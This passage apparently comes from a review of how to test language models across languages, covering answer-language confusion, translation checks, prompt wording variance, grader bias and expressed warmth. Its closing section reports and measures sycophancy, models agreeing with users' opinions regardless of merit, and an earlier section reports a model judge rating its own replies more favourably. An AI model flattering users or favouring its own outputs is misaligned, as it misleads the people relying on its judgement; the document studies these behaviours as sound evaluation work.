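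Script cannot be the whole explanation, since Indonesian uses the same alphabet as English. Models also seem to have a general tendency to answer mixed prompts in a language other than English, which Oh and colleagues suggest may come from the training data. In the two model families they compared, post-training to match human preferences strengthened this tendency.

In *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) question whether a prompt has a single expected language. An English speaker with limited Korean might ask a question in Korean but prefer the explanation in English. They gave models a conversation that revealed the user's language abilities, followed by a question that mixed languages. EXAONE 3.5 mostly answered in the matrix language of the question. When English speakers with limited Korean asked in Korean, it used a suitable language only 2% of the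 time. The study's standard for a suitable language is debatable, though, because only 70.6% of 25 bilingual people's choices agreed with it.

Their result also differs from that of Oh and colleagues, who found that a newer EXAONE model often ignored the matrix language when it was English. The two studies used different models, prompts and scoring. Jang and colleagues classified replies by their grammar, so they would count an English reply full of Korean nouns as English, whereas fastText might label some of its sentences Korean.

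A prompt can also become mixed by accident, for example when a user pastes in foreign text. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) put a Hindi sentence before English trivia questions. The sentence told the model to ignore it as irrelevant, yet 58.2% of the small Llama 3.1 model's answers contained Hindi script. Four other small models used Hindi script in at most 1.2% of answers. Llama had answered 148 of the affected questions correctly without the Hindi sentence. When the sentence was added, 120 of those answers were still correct, but the automatic scorer marked them wrong because it expected English spelling. A tester who saw only the scores would have mistaken these changes of script for factual errors.

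### Working through a mixed prompt

One of Oh and colleagues' simple prompts is "What is the reason for doing a 워밍업 세트 before the main 운동?" The Korean words mean "warm-up set" and "exercise". The grammar is English, and so are 37 of the 44 letters and characters (84%). People expect an English reply, but a model may reply in Korean if it is influenced by the last word, which is Korean.

To test whether the last word matters, a tester could send the question 50 times, then add "today" to the end and send it another 50 times. The addition barely changes the meaning and raises the English share only to 86%, but the question now ends in English. If the model then replies in English much more often, the last word is probably responsible. Replacing "워밍업 세트" with "warm-up set" while keeping "운동" at the end would test whether the proportion of each script matters. Adding "Answer in English" at the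 start would show whether the model can answer this question in English.

The tester should also read some of the replies, because a check of only the opening line can miss a change of language. For example, GPT-5.1 began its answer to a similar question about artificial intelligence with an English sentence and continued in Korean.

### Romanised text, dialects and newer models

Many people write languages such as Hindi in Latin letters, as in "aap kaise hain" ("how are you?"). *The Invisible Gap* (2026) cites a collection of patients' WhatsApp messages in which 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were romanised, and notes that three well-known multilingual benchmarks include no romanised text. Scorers that rely on script would label romanised Hindi as English.

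Script needs its own check. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) reports that a model's mixed Hindi and English was fluent, but many outputs included Hindi script where people would normally use Latin letters. Even a reply in the right language and script may be worse when the user writes in romanised text. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) had models assess the urgency of real health questions in five Indian languages and Nepali. Performance was up to 24 points lower on romanised messages than on those in native script.

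There is less evidence on dialects. Marchisio and colleagues tested only standard varieties, and no later study appears to have addressed this. A scorer that treats Arabic as one language will pass a reply in formal Arabic to a question in Egyptian Arabic, even if the reply sounds stiff to the user.

The newest models in Oh and colleagues' study date from late 2025, so current models may do better. *BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested five frontier models as agents that carry out tasks with software tools in 23 languages. All five kept to the user's language less consistently in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. In a sample of failures, 91.2% of the switches were into English, the opposite of the tendency that Oh and colleagues found. This is possibly because the agents' tool names and codes stayed in English, so every task included some English.

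### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to name the language in the prompt. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng, 2026) tested this on news summaries written by the small Llama 3. Naming the language cut the share of wrong-language replies from 99% to 2% in Thai, but only from nearly 100% to 27% in Korean. The user or the app must also know the right language in advance, and a fixed choice hinders people who switch languages on purpose.

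Giving the model a rule for choosing the language is less reliable. When Oh and colleagues told models to reply in the matrix language, Gemini 3 Pro replied in English to 97% of the English questions that contained Korean nouns, but GPT-5.1 did so for only 41%. Qwen 2.5 fell to 26%, far below its result without the rule. A simpler rule, such as replying in the language of the latest message, may work better. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), a study of how people switch languages with chatbots, gave GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick that rule because its researchers did not trust the models to infer the language.

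Developers who control how the model selects tokens can raise the scores of all tokens in the target script. Ukarapol and colleagues reduced wrong-language replies in Korean to 10% this way. The basic version did not slow the model down, but a version that raises the scores only when the model's prediction is uncertain cut generation speed by about a quarter, from 1,146 to 838 tokens a second. Both versions work less well for languages that use the Latin alphabet.

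Zhang and colleagues instead trained a small add-on network to identify which scripts are acceptable at each step and block the others. In Qwen3-8B's translations, unwanted Latin text fell from 12.1% of replies to 2.0%. But the network also blocks some legitimate mixing of scripts. Where the reference translations did contain Latin letters, the share of Qwen3-8B's translations containing any fell from 46% to 26%, compared with 38% of the references.

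Steering the model towards the target language requires access to its internals and knowledge of that language. Sterz and colleagues tested steering on the small Llama 3.1. When mostly non-English prompts asked for a reply in a different language, steering raised the model's pass rate from 33% to 94%, and the share of questions it answered correctly in the right language rose from 17% to 25%. But when the model only had to reply in the language of the prompt, which it already did well, steering lowered its accuracy from 64% to 61%.

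Training can change which language a model answers in. Oh and colleagues trained OLMo 3.1 on only 1,079 pairs of replies to mixed Korean and English questions, with the reply in the question's main (matrix) language marked as better. After training, the model answered English questions containing Korean nouns in English eight or nine percentage points more often. The pass rate also rose from 32% to just under 50% on questions with Chinese nouns, which were not in the training data. However, the model still failed often, and it got about four points worse on English instructions about Korean texts.

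Training on whole replies can also damage other abilities, because it changes the probability of every token when only one may be wrong. Choo and colleagues' method, TLPO, finds the first wrong-language token, considers the 16 most probable tokens at that position, and shifts probability towards those in the right language. They compared it with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the preference method that Oh and colleagues used.

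| Average over four models and four languages (%) | Pass rate, English allowed | Accuracy on other tasks | Pass rate, English counted as an error | Accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 96.7 | 58.4 | 63.3 | 58.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 99.1 | 50.7 | 47.2 | 50.7 |
| DPO | 98.3 | 55.9 | 72.7 | 54.6 |
| TLPO | 99.2 | 58.1 | 77.6 | 56.2 |

When English words were allowed, TLPO nearly eliminated language confusion with almost no loss of accuracy. Training the models to avoid English altogether lowered accuracy by about two points, and more than a fifth of replies still contained a word in the wrong language. Choo and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because the models draw on English for much of their knowledge and reasoning. Unless users object to English technical terms, developers have little reason to remove them.

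## Setting up a fair comparison between languages

Once a model reliably answers in the expected language, a tester can compare its replies across languages. Suppose it praises a business plan more warmly in Hindi than in Russian. The language may be the cause, but the difference could also arise because the wording of the Russian translation invited a blunter opinion, because the single reply collected in each language was unusual, or because the grader scores Hindi replies more generously. Testers can rule out most of these other explanations, but they have to plan for them before collecting replies.

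### Translated or natively written prompts

Most testers use parallel prompts, whose meaning matches as closely as possible in every language. They usually write the prompts in English and translate them, so they can compare the replies question by question. If Swedish and English speakers each wrote their own questions, the replies might differ only because the questions did.

However, a translated question keeps the assumptions of the original. To test how well translated tests can replace native ones, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, ran 29 models on machine translations of MMLU, a widely used English multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and on tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. Where a native exam covered much the same curriculum as MMLU, the two tests ranked the models similarly, with an agreement of up to 0.89 on a scale where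 1 means the same order. For a quiz about Swedish people and events, agreement fell to 0.51. After the researchers accounted for each model's size and general ability in Swedish, scores on the translated test did not significantly improve predictions of the quiz scores. The quiz was also the only test with open answers, so its format may explain part of the drop in agreement.

Translated tests also seem to match local opinion less well than tests written locally. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026) cites earlier work in which scores on translated tests had a correlation of 0.47 with local people's judgements, compared with 0.68 for locally written tests. Parallel prompts are therefore better for testing whether a model treats the same request differently across languages, and native prompts are better for testing how well it serves Swedish speakers.

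A compromise between the two is to have native speakers memorise a task and then describe it in their own words. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) did this with German and Spanish speakers so that the prompt would not read like a translation. This method keeps the request without the English phrasing, but each writer may stress something slightly different.

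### Checking the translations

A small translation error can change the meaning of a question. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) describes a French moral question in which "wrong" had become "faux", which means factually false, and a Danish question that asked about stopping time instead of stopping distance. Translation errors were associated with a drop in accuracy of about 6–8 percentage points, even after the researchers accounted for faults already in the English. The ranking of the models hardly changed, since they all faced the same errors. The errors therefore matter little when choosing between models, but they distort comparisons between languages, because they lower scores in translated languages such as Danish and not in English.

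The easiest check is back-translation, in which a second translator translates the prompt back into English and the tester compares it with the original. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), a study of advice about relationships, repeated its main analyses using only prompts whose back-translations were at least 0.95 similar to the original, and 59 of 60 differences kept their direction. Back-translation can still miss a change of tone, because a polite Japanese request and a curt one may be translated back into the same English sentence.

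A model can also check a translation for errors directly. For the study of translation errors, professional translators marked the mistakes in 225 passages in nine languages, and the researchers compared their marks with those of five automatic checkers. GPT-5.2 did best, scoring 0.55 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. The others scored 0.28 or less. A checker like this can help a human reviewer find suspicious passages, but it cannot replace the reviewer.

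The most informative check is to repeat the whole test with a second, independent translation. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri did this in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) with the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis. They gave five models the official English, Spanish and French versions, and then new machine translations into Spanish and French. The models' positions still differed between languages, but the size and sometimes the direction of particular shifts depended on the wording and the choice of questionnaire.

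### Multiple-choice or open questions

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score because the answer is a letter or a number in every language. The tester needs no judge, and the response language hardly matters. But few people talk to a chatbot this way, and making a model choose can change its answer. *GYROval* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about the direction of that change. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the ranking of models reversed completely between some formats, and signs of bias were weaker in open-ended answers.

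Open questions are closer to what users see, but the replies are harder to compare and usually need a grader. Testers should use both formats if they can, as Jain and Chopra did with their advice questions and their quiz about national cultures. A difference that appears in both is less likely to be caused by the format.

### Separating prompt language from response language

To separate the effects of prompt language and response language, a tester comparing two languages needs all four combinations. Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, asked five models 68 questions about ethics, culture, health and social life in both English and Norwegian, and requested answers to each version in both languages. They kept a model's replies to a question only if it answered in all four conditions, which left 1,348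 replies.

| Average length in words | English answer | Norwegian answer |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 427.8 | 203.8 |
| Norwegian prompt | 268.2 | 344.6 |

Each column keeps the response language constant. Answers were shorter when the prompt was in the other language, by 37% for English answers and 41% for Norwegian answers. Each row compares answers in different languages, which is less reliable because Norwegian joins words into compounds and needs more tokens. After an English prompt, for example, Norwegian answers had 52% fewer words than English answers but only 25% fewer tokens.

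Nguyen and colleagues describe this as an effect of prompt language, though their statistical analysis also shows that it depends heavily on the response language. The figures fit a mismatch between the two languages better. If Norwegian prompts simply made models terse, they would shorten answers in both languages. Instead, they shortened English answers by 160 words and lengthened Norwegian ones by 141. Averaged over both response languages, English prompts produced 316 words and Norwegian prompts 306, which is almost no difference. The gap between matched and mixed conditions is much larger:

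(427.8 + 344.6) ÷ 2 − (203.8 + 268.2) ÷ 2 = 386.2 − 236.0 = 150.2 words

Even this may be an effect of instructions about the response language, such as "answer in Norwegian", rather than of the mismatch. Only the mixed prompts included one, and models may write less whenever a prompt opens that way. A cleaner experiment would include such an instruction in all four conditions, so that some English questions began with "answer in English". It would also write the instruction in each language half of the time. If the matched answers were still longer, the mismatch would be the more likely cause.

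Three of the models were also limited to 1,000 tokens per reply, and Norwegian text uses them up faster. Of 110 replies that stopped without closing punctuation, 58 were Norwegian answers to Norwegian prompts. The average for that condition is therefore probably too low, and the true reduction may be larger than 41%.

The same table can hold warmth scores or error rates instead of word counts. A difference in warmth between rows would be due to the prompt language, and a difference between columns would be due to the response language. The response language can also affect content. When asked in English about infant formula, Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended American brands when it answered in English and brands for the Norwegian market when told to answer in Norwegian. This is a single example, and the word "Norwegian" in the instruction may have suggested a user in Norway.

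### Locating a model's neutral point

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) varied language, model and topic in the same experiment to compare the size of each effect. It tested 11 models from nine developers in 16 languages on 14 social and political topics, such as immigration, healthcare and AI regulation. For each of the 2,464 combinations, the model wrote ten passages arguing for a position, ten arguing against it and ten in response to neutral requests, about 74,000 passages in all.

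The prompts came from a template with five sentence frames, five aspects of each topic and five words for each stance, which gives 125 possible prompts per stance. One example is "Write a news article about climate change focusing on mitigation, supporting environmental policies." A neutral version replaces "supporting" with a word such as "regarding".

The researchers wanted to know where a model's neutral writing falls between its own two sides. They converted every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. For each cell, they trained a linear probe to tell the ten passages in favour from the ten against, and then applied it to the neutral ones. Each neutral passage received a score

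s = 2p − 1

where p is the probability, according to the probe, that the passage argues in favour. A passage exactly between the two sides has p = 0.5 and s = 0, while one with p = 0.8 scores 0.6 and leans towards the case in favour. The researchers did this with three embedding models, put the results on a common scale and averaged them over the ten passages. The average is the cell's neutral point.

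Because the model writes both sides in the same language, nobody has to translate its replies or decide what counts as a balanced view in Thai. However, the neutral point is relative to those two sides, so it can move if the model argues one of them differently, as well as if the neutral passages change.

Human readers agreed with the probe only moderately. Three people who had not seen its scores rated passages in English, Spanish, Greek and Russian. For single passages, their ratings correlated with the probe's scores at 0.31–0.37, compared with 0.64 between two human raters. For averages by topic, the correlation was 0.51–0.77. The method is therefore better suited to finding broad patterns than to judging a single reply.

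The researchers then divided the variance of the scores, a measure of how widely they spread, among its sources.

| Source of variation | Share of total variance (%) |
|---|---|
| Differences within a cell, mostly wording | 88.0 |
| Language combined with topic | 6.4 |
| Topic | 3.1 |
| Language alone | 1.0 |
| Model, alone or combined with the others | 1.4 |

The last four rows make up the systematic part, which is 12% of the total. Language-related terms account for 62% of that part, topic for 26% and model-related terms for 12%. On this measure, the choice of language matters about five times as much as the choice of model, and the wording of the request matters far more than either.

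Almost all of the language effect depends on the topic. On democracy, neutral passages were most favourable in Arabic and least favourable in Japanese. On AI regulation the order was reversed, with Japanese leaning in favour and Arabic slightly against. A developer therefore could not remove the differences by applying the same correction to a language on every topic. The differences also did not clearly follow national values. Amayuelas and colleagues compared the neutral points with the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, and found no significant correlation on any of 11 topics, although 16 languages are too few for a sensitive test.

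### How many wordings to use

These figures show how little a tester can learn from one prompt per language. Set the total variance to 1. Language, alone and combined with topic, accounts for about 0.074 of it, so the typical spread between languages is √0.074 = 0.27 standard deviations. Differences within a cell account for 0.88, a spread of √0.88 = 0.94. If the tester averages the scores from n different wordings, the error is

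error = 0.94 ÷ √n

With one prompt for each combination of model, language and topic, the error is 0.94, more than three times the language effect. With ten prompts, it is 0.30, still slightly larger than the effect. Reducing it to 0.09, a third of the effect, takes about 107 prompts per combination.

Averaging over topics or models can reduce the number needed in each cell, but the result then describes only the average. Using the same wordings in every language can also help, because if a phrasing makes replies more favourable in both Thai and English, its effect cancels out when the tester subtracts one language's score from the other's.

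Repeating the same prompt many times is a poor substitute for new wordings. Amayuelas and colleagues regenerated the neutral passages of five models at temperature 0, with almost no randomness. The share of variance within cells barely changed, from 87.3% to 86.8%. With k wordings and r runs of each, the error is given by

error² = W ÷ k + R ÷ (k × r)

where W is the variance between wordings and R the variance between runs of the same wording. More runs reduce only the second term. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) points out that close agreement between runs supports a conclusion about that one prompt and model, and nothing wider.

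How much results vary between prompt wordings, and how much between runs of the same prompt, depends on the task. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), differences between runs of the same prompt made up 11–34% of the variance, enough for a single run to mislead. A small pilot with several wordings and several runs of each will show whether the rest of the budget should go to more wordings or more runs.

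### Telling language from wording

The main limitation of the neutral-point study is that it tested all 11 models on the same translations. Claude Opus 4.7 translated each phrase in the templates once. If its Thai word for "regarding" sounded slightly approving, that word could shift every model's results in the same direction, and the shift would look like an effect of Thai. The average of any ten models predicted the eleventh's differences between languages with a mean correlation of 0.61, but the shared translations could have contributed to that agreement.

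Most of the translations were probably sound. Another model gave 88.9% of the 1,770 translated phrases its top mark for equivalence. Two kinds of automatic check flagged the same 124 phrases, 94 of them stance words such as "supporting", and human review of these is unfinished. Back-translation reproduced only 46–63% of phrases exactly, but this understates the quality of the translations because a correct translation of "supporting" may come back as "in favour of".

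Amayuelas and colleagues also found that swapping one neutral stance word for another in the same language moved the neutral point by 0.163, compared with 0.284 for changing the language. To explain the whole language effect, a new translation would need to have a considerably larger effect than a synonym swap. It might, since it would change every phrase in the prompt at once.

The selection of prompts adds to the uncertainty. The researchers drew ten of the 125 prompts separately for each language, topic and side, and gave the same ten to every model, so the Thai prompts on immigration might by chance have been more about jobs than the English ones. Correcting for such differences in subject hardly changed the results. But up to 45.3% of the variance within cells was common to all models answering the same prompt. Averaged over ten prompts, this could account for up to 4.0 of the 6.4 percentage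 points attributed to language combined with topic (0.453 × 88.0 ÷ 10 = 4.0), so the 62% figure may well be too high.

To separate the effect of language from that of wording, researchers need several independent versions of the same prompts in every language, including English. Three native speakers of each language could each write a full set of prompts from the same brief, and every model would answer all of them. If results varied as much among the three Thai versions as between Thai and English, wording alone could explain the difference. Language would be the more likely cause if the Thai versions produced similar results that differed from the English ones.

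The closest existing design comes from Levy Yeyati and colleagues, who used two Spanish translations, two French translations, and paraphrases in all three languages. Even a complete version of this design would leave some overlap between the effects of translation and language, because a language may have no neutral equivalent for an English phrase. In that case the slant is part of the language, and users will encounter it however carefully the tester translates.

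### Which models to test

Someone who plans to use one model should test that model, since an average across models can hide large differences between them. When Nguyen and colleagues had models answer English prompts in Norwegian instead of English, GPT-4o's average answer fell from 543 words to 157, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell only from 171 to 126. A ranking in one language may also not hold in another. Levy Yeyati and colleagues compared five models, and on each axis four or five of the ten pairs changed order when the questionnaire was in Spanish or French instead of English, though some of the models had been close together in English.

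Comparing models with a common origin can reveal more about the causes of language-dependent behaviour. Jain and Chopra tested two models derived from Mistral Small. Sarvam-M, which the company Sarvam adapted for India, gave its better answers in English and Hindi, while Magistral, Mistral's own version, gave its better answers in English, Chinese and Portuguese. The two share their pretraining, so their later training probably explains the difference.

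Testers should also record the exact version of each model, because a provider can change the system behind a public name. The models in the neutral-point study were in use in early 2026, but some were already older, and several were small, fast models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether the strongest current models vary as much.

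### Who grades the replies

Fluent human readers are the best graders of tone and quality, but they are expensive and do not always agree. The two English raters in the neutral-point study gave the same score on a five-point scale 62% of the time and scores within one point 90% of the time. Most researchers instead use model judges, which can grade thousands of replies in dozens of languages.

Studies that use model judges often don't check them in the languages being tested. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used model judges for multilingual or low-resource work. Fifteen relied on a single family of models, and eight did not check the judge against human ratings or known answers. Others checked it only in English, where it was least likely to fail. In one of the papers, judges' agreement across 25 languages averaged about 0.3, where 0 is chance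 and 1 is perfect.

A judge may also score the same content differently in different languages. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave eight judges professionally translated versions of the same questions and answers in 23 languages. On a scale from 1 to 5, average scores differed by 0.4–0.5 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages. Hindi and Hebrew were near the top, and Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. A tester using such a judge could find a half-point advantage for Hindi over another language even if the model's replies were equally good in both.

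Researchers normally validate a judge by checking how often it prefers the better of two answers in the same language. This check does not reveal this bias, because a judge that adds half a point to every Hindi answer still puts two Hindi answers in the right order. In this study, subtracting a fixed amount for each language closed only 61% of the gap between languages in how many answers passed a fixed score. The rest remained partly because the bias varied from one answer to another.

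The direction of the bias also varies between studies. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which low-resource languages received lower scores. In its own tests, judges chose between an English answer and one in another language, and most favoured English when the question was in English. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) found no general preference for English. Changing a comparison from English to Chinese, or to a mixture of the two, reversed 10.7–14.4% of the judges' choices. But when two answers were translations of each other, the judges usually called a tie, and otherwise chose the Chinese one more often. Testers therefore need to measure their own judge's bias on their own task, for example by having it grade the same replies in professional translation.

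Translation can also show whether a difference survives an unknown bias. In Jain and Chopra's check, English answers outscored Hindi ones both in their original languages and with the languages swapped. Let E and H be the true quality of the English and Hindi answers, and b any bonus the judge gives to text in Hindi. The two results are then

E > H + b and E + b > H

Adding them gives E > H, whether b is positive or negative. Neither result alone would be enough. The argument assumes that the bonus is the same for every answer and that translation doesn't change quality, so a fluent reader should check some of the translations.

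Model judges can also favour their own replies. In a second part of the neutral-point study, three model judges assessed whether the 11 models had argued both sides of a topic equally willingly. Cohere's Command A rated its own replies as even-handed 12.9 percentage points more often than the other two judges did. It also appeared to apply the refusal scale in reverse. The other two judges, from Google and OpenAI, rated 85.9% and 97.2% of pairs as even-handed, respectively, but they agreed on which topics were worst, so comparisons between topics were more trustworthy than the overall rates.

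Jain and Chopra also used Cohere's Command A as their judge, and two of the five models they tested came from Cohere. A bias toward Cohere's style would probably raise those models' scores in every language, so it would distort comparisons between models more than comparisons between languages. The simplest precaution is to use two judges from developers whose models are not in the test, and to have fluent readers grade a sample of responses in each language without knowing which model wrote them.

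## Measuring tone and expressed values

Researchers compare the tone of replies by their expressed values. These are the values a reply displays, such as warmth or caution, regardless of what values the model may be said to hold. Researchers have looked for them in real conversations, replies to advice questions, and answers to questionnaires made for people.

Real conversations show what users receive, but people who write in Hindi may ask for different things from people who write in Russian. Advice questions let a tester make the same request in every language, though someone has to choose and translate the requests. Questionnaires produce scores that researchers can compare with human ones, but few users ask a chatbot to rate itself on traits such as imagination.

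### Real conversations

Anthropic's comparison of 20 languages uses real conversations with Claude. It started from the 3,307 values listed in *Values in the Wild* (2025), an earlier Anthropic study. Human reviewers in that study found that the extracted values matched the conversations 98.8% of the time. For the language comparison, the researchers grouped the values by hand into 339 groups, because thousands were too many to compare usefully one by one.

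They then sampled 309,815 conversations in which the user had given Claude a subjective task, about 5,000 for each combination of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 languages. *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, a news article in The Decoder, adds that the conversations came from two weeks in May 2026 and that Sonnet 4.6 labelled them. The model marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in Claude's replies and recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

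Each conversation thus became a row of 339 yes-or-no labels. Dimensionality reduction, which replaces many measurements with a few that keep the main patterns, then reduced these labels to four axes that reflect which values tend to occur together. For example, replies labelled "warm" were often also labelled "encouraging" and less often "rigorous".

| Axis | Typical values at each end | Languages furthest towards each end |
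|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodation; harm reduction | Arabic; English |
| Warmth or rigour | Encouragement; accuracy | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Nuance; compliance | English; Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Intellectual humility; results orientation | Dutch; Indonesian |

Of the four axes, the languages differed most on warmth versus rigour and candour versus execution. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language and humour and more often affirmed the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. English and Arabic fell on opposite sides of all four axes.

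Some of these contrasts overlap. "Accommodation" and "respect for preferences" each count towards both deference and brevity, so Arabic's leanings towards deference and brevity may partly be the same behaviour measured twice. The Decoder notes that only the first two axes in the table are true opposites. Claude could be candid and focused on results in the same conversation, so a lean towards execution in Indonesian does not necessarily mean less honesty.

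Before comparing languages, the researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the user's own values. Without this adjustment, Claude might look warm in Hindi only because Hindi speakers asked for comfort more often or wrote more warmly. The axes capture 15% of the variation that remained after the adjustment.

The adjustment can remove only the differences that the labels record. Two people may both ask for career advice but differ in age, profession or region, and Anthropic says that signals of these differences may also affect the values Claude expresses. Claude.ai's Hindi-speaking and Russian-speaking users may differ in all these ways. The study is therefore good evidence that the two groups receive different replies, but weaker evidence that a bilingual person would notice a change after switching from Russian to Hindi.

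The labelling is another weak point, because Sonnet 4.6 labelled its own replies and those of two closely related models. Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but according to The Decoder it does not rule out remaining language bias. Hindi needs particular care, because the judges that Zhou, Resck and colleagues tested gave it generous quality scores. A labeller could similarly overstate warmth in Hindi, for instance by counting an ordinary courtesy as a sign of affection.

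### How large a difference in warmth is

Anthropic's article ranks the languages but gives the size of differences only between models, so this example compares two models. On the warmth axis, Sonnet 4.6 was on average 0.17 standard deviations towards warmth and Opus 4.6 was 0.10 towards rigour, so the gap, d, is 0.27. One standard deviation is the typical spread across all conversations.

To put this in plain terms, suppose someone picks one reply at random from each model. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for both, the probability that the Sonnet reply is the warmer one is

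P = Φ(d ÷ √2) = Φ(0.27 ÷ 1.41) = Φ(0.19) ≈ 0.58

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The √2 comes from comparing two random replies, since the variance of their difference is twice that of one reply. With no gap at all, the probability would be 50%. A user who saw one reply from each model would therefore find Opus the warmer one 42% of the time. The largest gap between models on any axis, 0.38 on deference or caution, gives 61%.

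A small change in the average has a larger effect on how often extreme replies occur. If a "very warm" reply is one at least two standard deviations above the overall average, then under the same assumptions 3.4% of Sonnet's replies and 1.8% of Opus's would be very warm. Tests for gushing feedback on a bad business plan should therefore measure the share of very warm replies as well as the average.

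The large sample also lets researchers detect differences that users would hardly notice. Each language had about 15,500 conversations, so the standard error of its average was about 1 ÷ √15,500 = 0.008 standard deviations, and the standard error of a difference between two languages was about 0.011. A gap of 0.03 would therefore be statistically significant, though it would change the probability above from 50% to less than 51%.

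### Advice in another language and advice from a persona

Testers can use advice questions to make the same request in every language. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, from August 2026, took 600 questions from an English forum about interpersonal problems, split equally among work, friends, relationships and family. The researchers translated them into 12 languages and gave them to eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

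The study tested whether researchers can replace a test in Korean with a common shortcut, asking the question in English and telling the model to answer in English as a native Korean speaker. This is close to cultural prompting, which means telling a model to answer as a person from a named country or culture would. The study compared these persona replies with native-language generation, in which the model received and answered the question in Korean and the researchers translated the answer into English.

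One question was about a boyfriend who always responds to feedback with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5 suggested telling him, when it wrote in Korean, that the feedback was meant to help the relationship, not as an attack. When it played a Korean speaker but wrote in English, it suggested telling him to take responsibility and stop defending himself. The difference was in substance as well as tone. In a separate task, the models had to choose whether the user should confront the other person, withdraw, or try a less direct approach such as mediation or compromise.

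| Recommended action (%) | Original English | Native-language generation | Native-speaker persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confront | 34.1 | 28.8 | 32.3 |
| Withdraw | 13.9 | 13.5 | 14.3 |
| Take a less direct approach | 52.0 | 57.6 | 53.4 |

Across the 12 languages, answering in the language itself lowered the share of confrontation by an average of 5.3 percentage points. The persona lowered it by 1.8 points, about a third as much. Languages with more confrontation in native-language answers often had more with the persona too.

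The tone results differed by measure, so counting friendly words alone could mislead a tester about warmth. A word-counting program found more positive and friendly vocabulary in the persona replies, but GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated the same replies as less attentive to people's feelings, less emotionally expressive, less formal and less concrete. They also contained less practical help, such as planning what to say or anticipating the other person's reaction.

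The gap also varied by language. For attention to feelings and for concreteness, the persona came closer to native-language generation in Japanese, Korean and Chinese than in several Romance and Germanic languages. Using personas instead of the languages themselves could therefore create false differences between, say, Korean and Italian, or hide real ones.

These results held up fairly well. On a subset of 100 questions and three models, Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with GPT-4o on the direction of the average difference for all five style qualities and for seven of eight kinds of practical guidance. Other wordings of the persona also increased confrontation compared with native-language generation. Translation could still have affected the tone, because both the questions and the answers were translated in the native-language condition. It is less likely to have affected the choice of action,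 since the final question was identical in both conditions.

The researchers did not ask any Korean speakers what advice they would give, so the study does not establish which version is closer to it. The dilemmas also came from an English forum and may reflect that forum's assumptions about when people should speak up.

### Agreement with the user

Warmth can turn into sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad, 2026) tested for sycophancy with 353 opinions adapted from tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. In each prompt, the user attributed one opinion to a friend and asked whether the model agreed, disagreed or was neutral. GPT-4o translated the prompts from English into five other languages and classified the replies.

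| Replies that agreed (%) | Arabic | Chinese | English | French | Portuguese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21 | 8 | 3 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 10 | 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36 | 43 | 11 | 43 | 2 | 35 |

Aldahlawi and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to reduce sycophancy have worked better in English and other high-resource languages than in Arabic. This doesn't easily explain why sycophancy rates are low in Portuguese and high in French, unless those languages differ in some other way.

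The full counts also suggest that Claude was simply more willing to take a side in Arabic than in English. In Arabic it agreed with 73 opinions and disagreed with 96, while in English it agreed with 11 and disagreed with 14. Among the replies that took a side, the share that agreed was therefore almost the same, at 43% in Arabic and 44% in English. GPT-4o mini looks more like a sycophant, because it agreed with 160 opinions in Arabic and disagreed with none. But the opinions came from both sides of the four topics, so the complete lack of disagreement may also reflect a problem with the translated prompt.

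The deeper difficulty is that agreement alone is not sycophancy. One of the opinions was that men and women should have equal rights, and a model can agree with that without flattering anyone. The friend in the prompt makes it harder still to tell whether the model is trying to please the user. A better test would present every claim twice, once with a user who believes it and once with a user who rejects it, and calculate

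sycophancy = share agreeing with the claim when the user believes it − share agreeing when the user rejects it

A model can agree with users more often in Arabic but be more sycophantic in English. In an invented example, it might agree with 45% of claims in Arabic whatever the user believes, which gives a sycophancy score of zero. In English it might agree with 18% of claims when the user believes them and 5% when the user rejects them, which gives a score of 13 percentage points.

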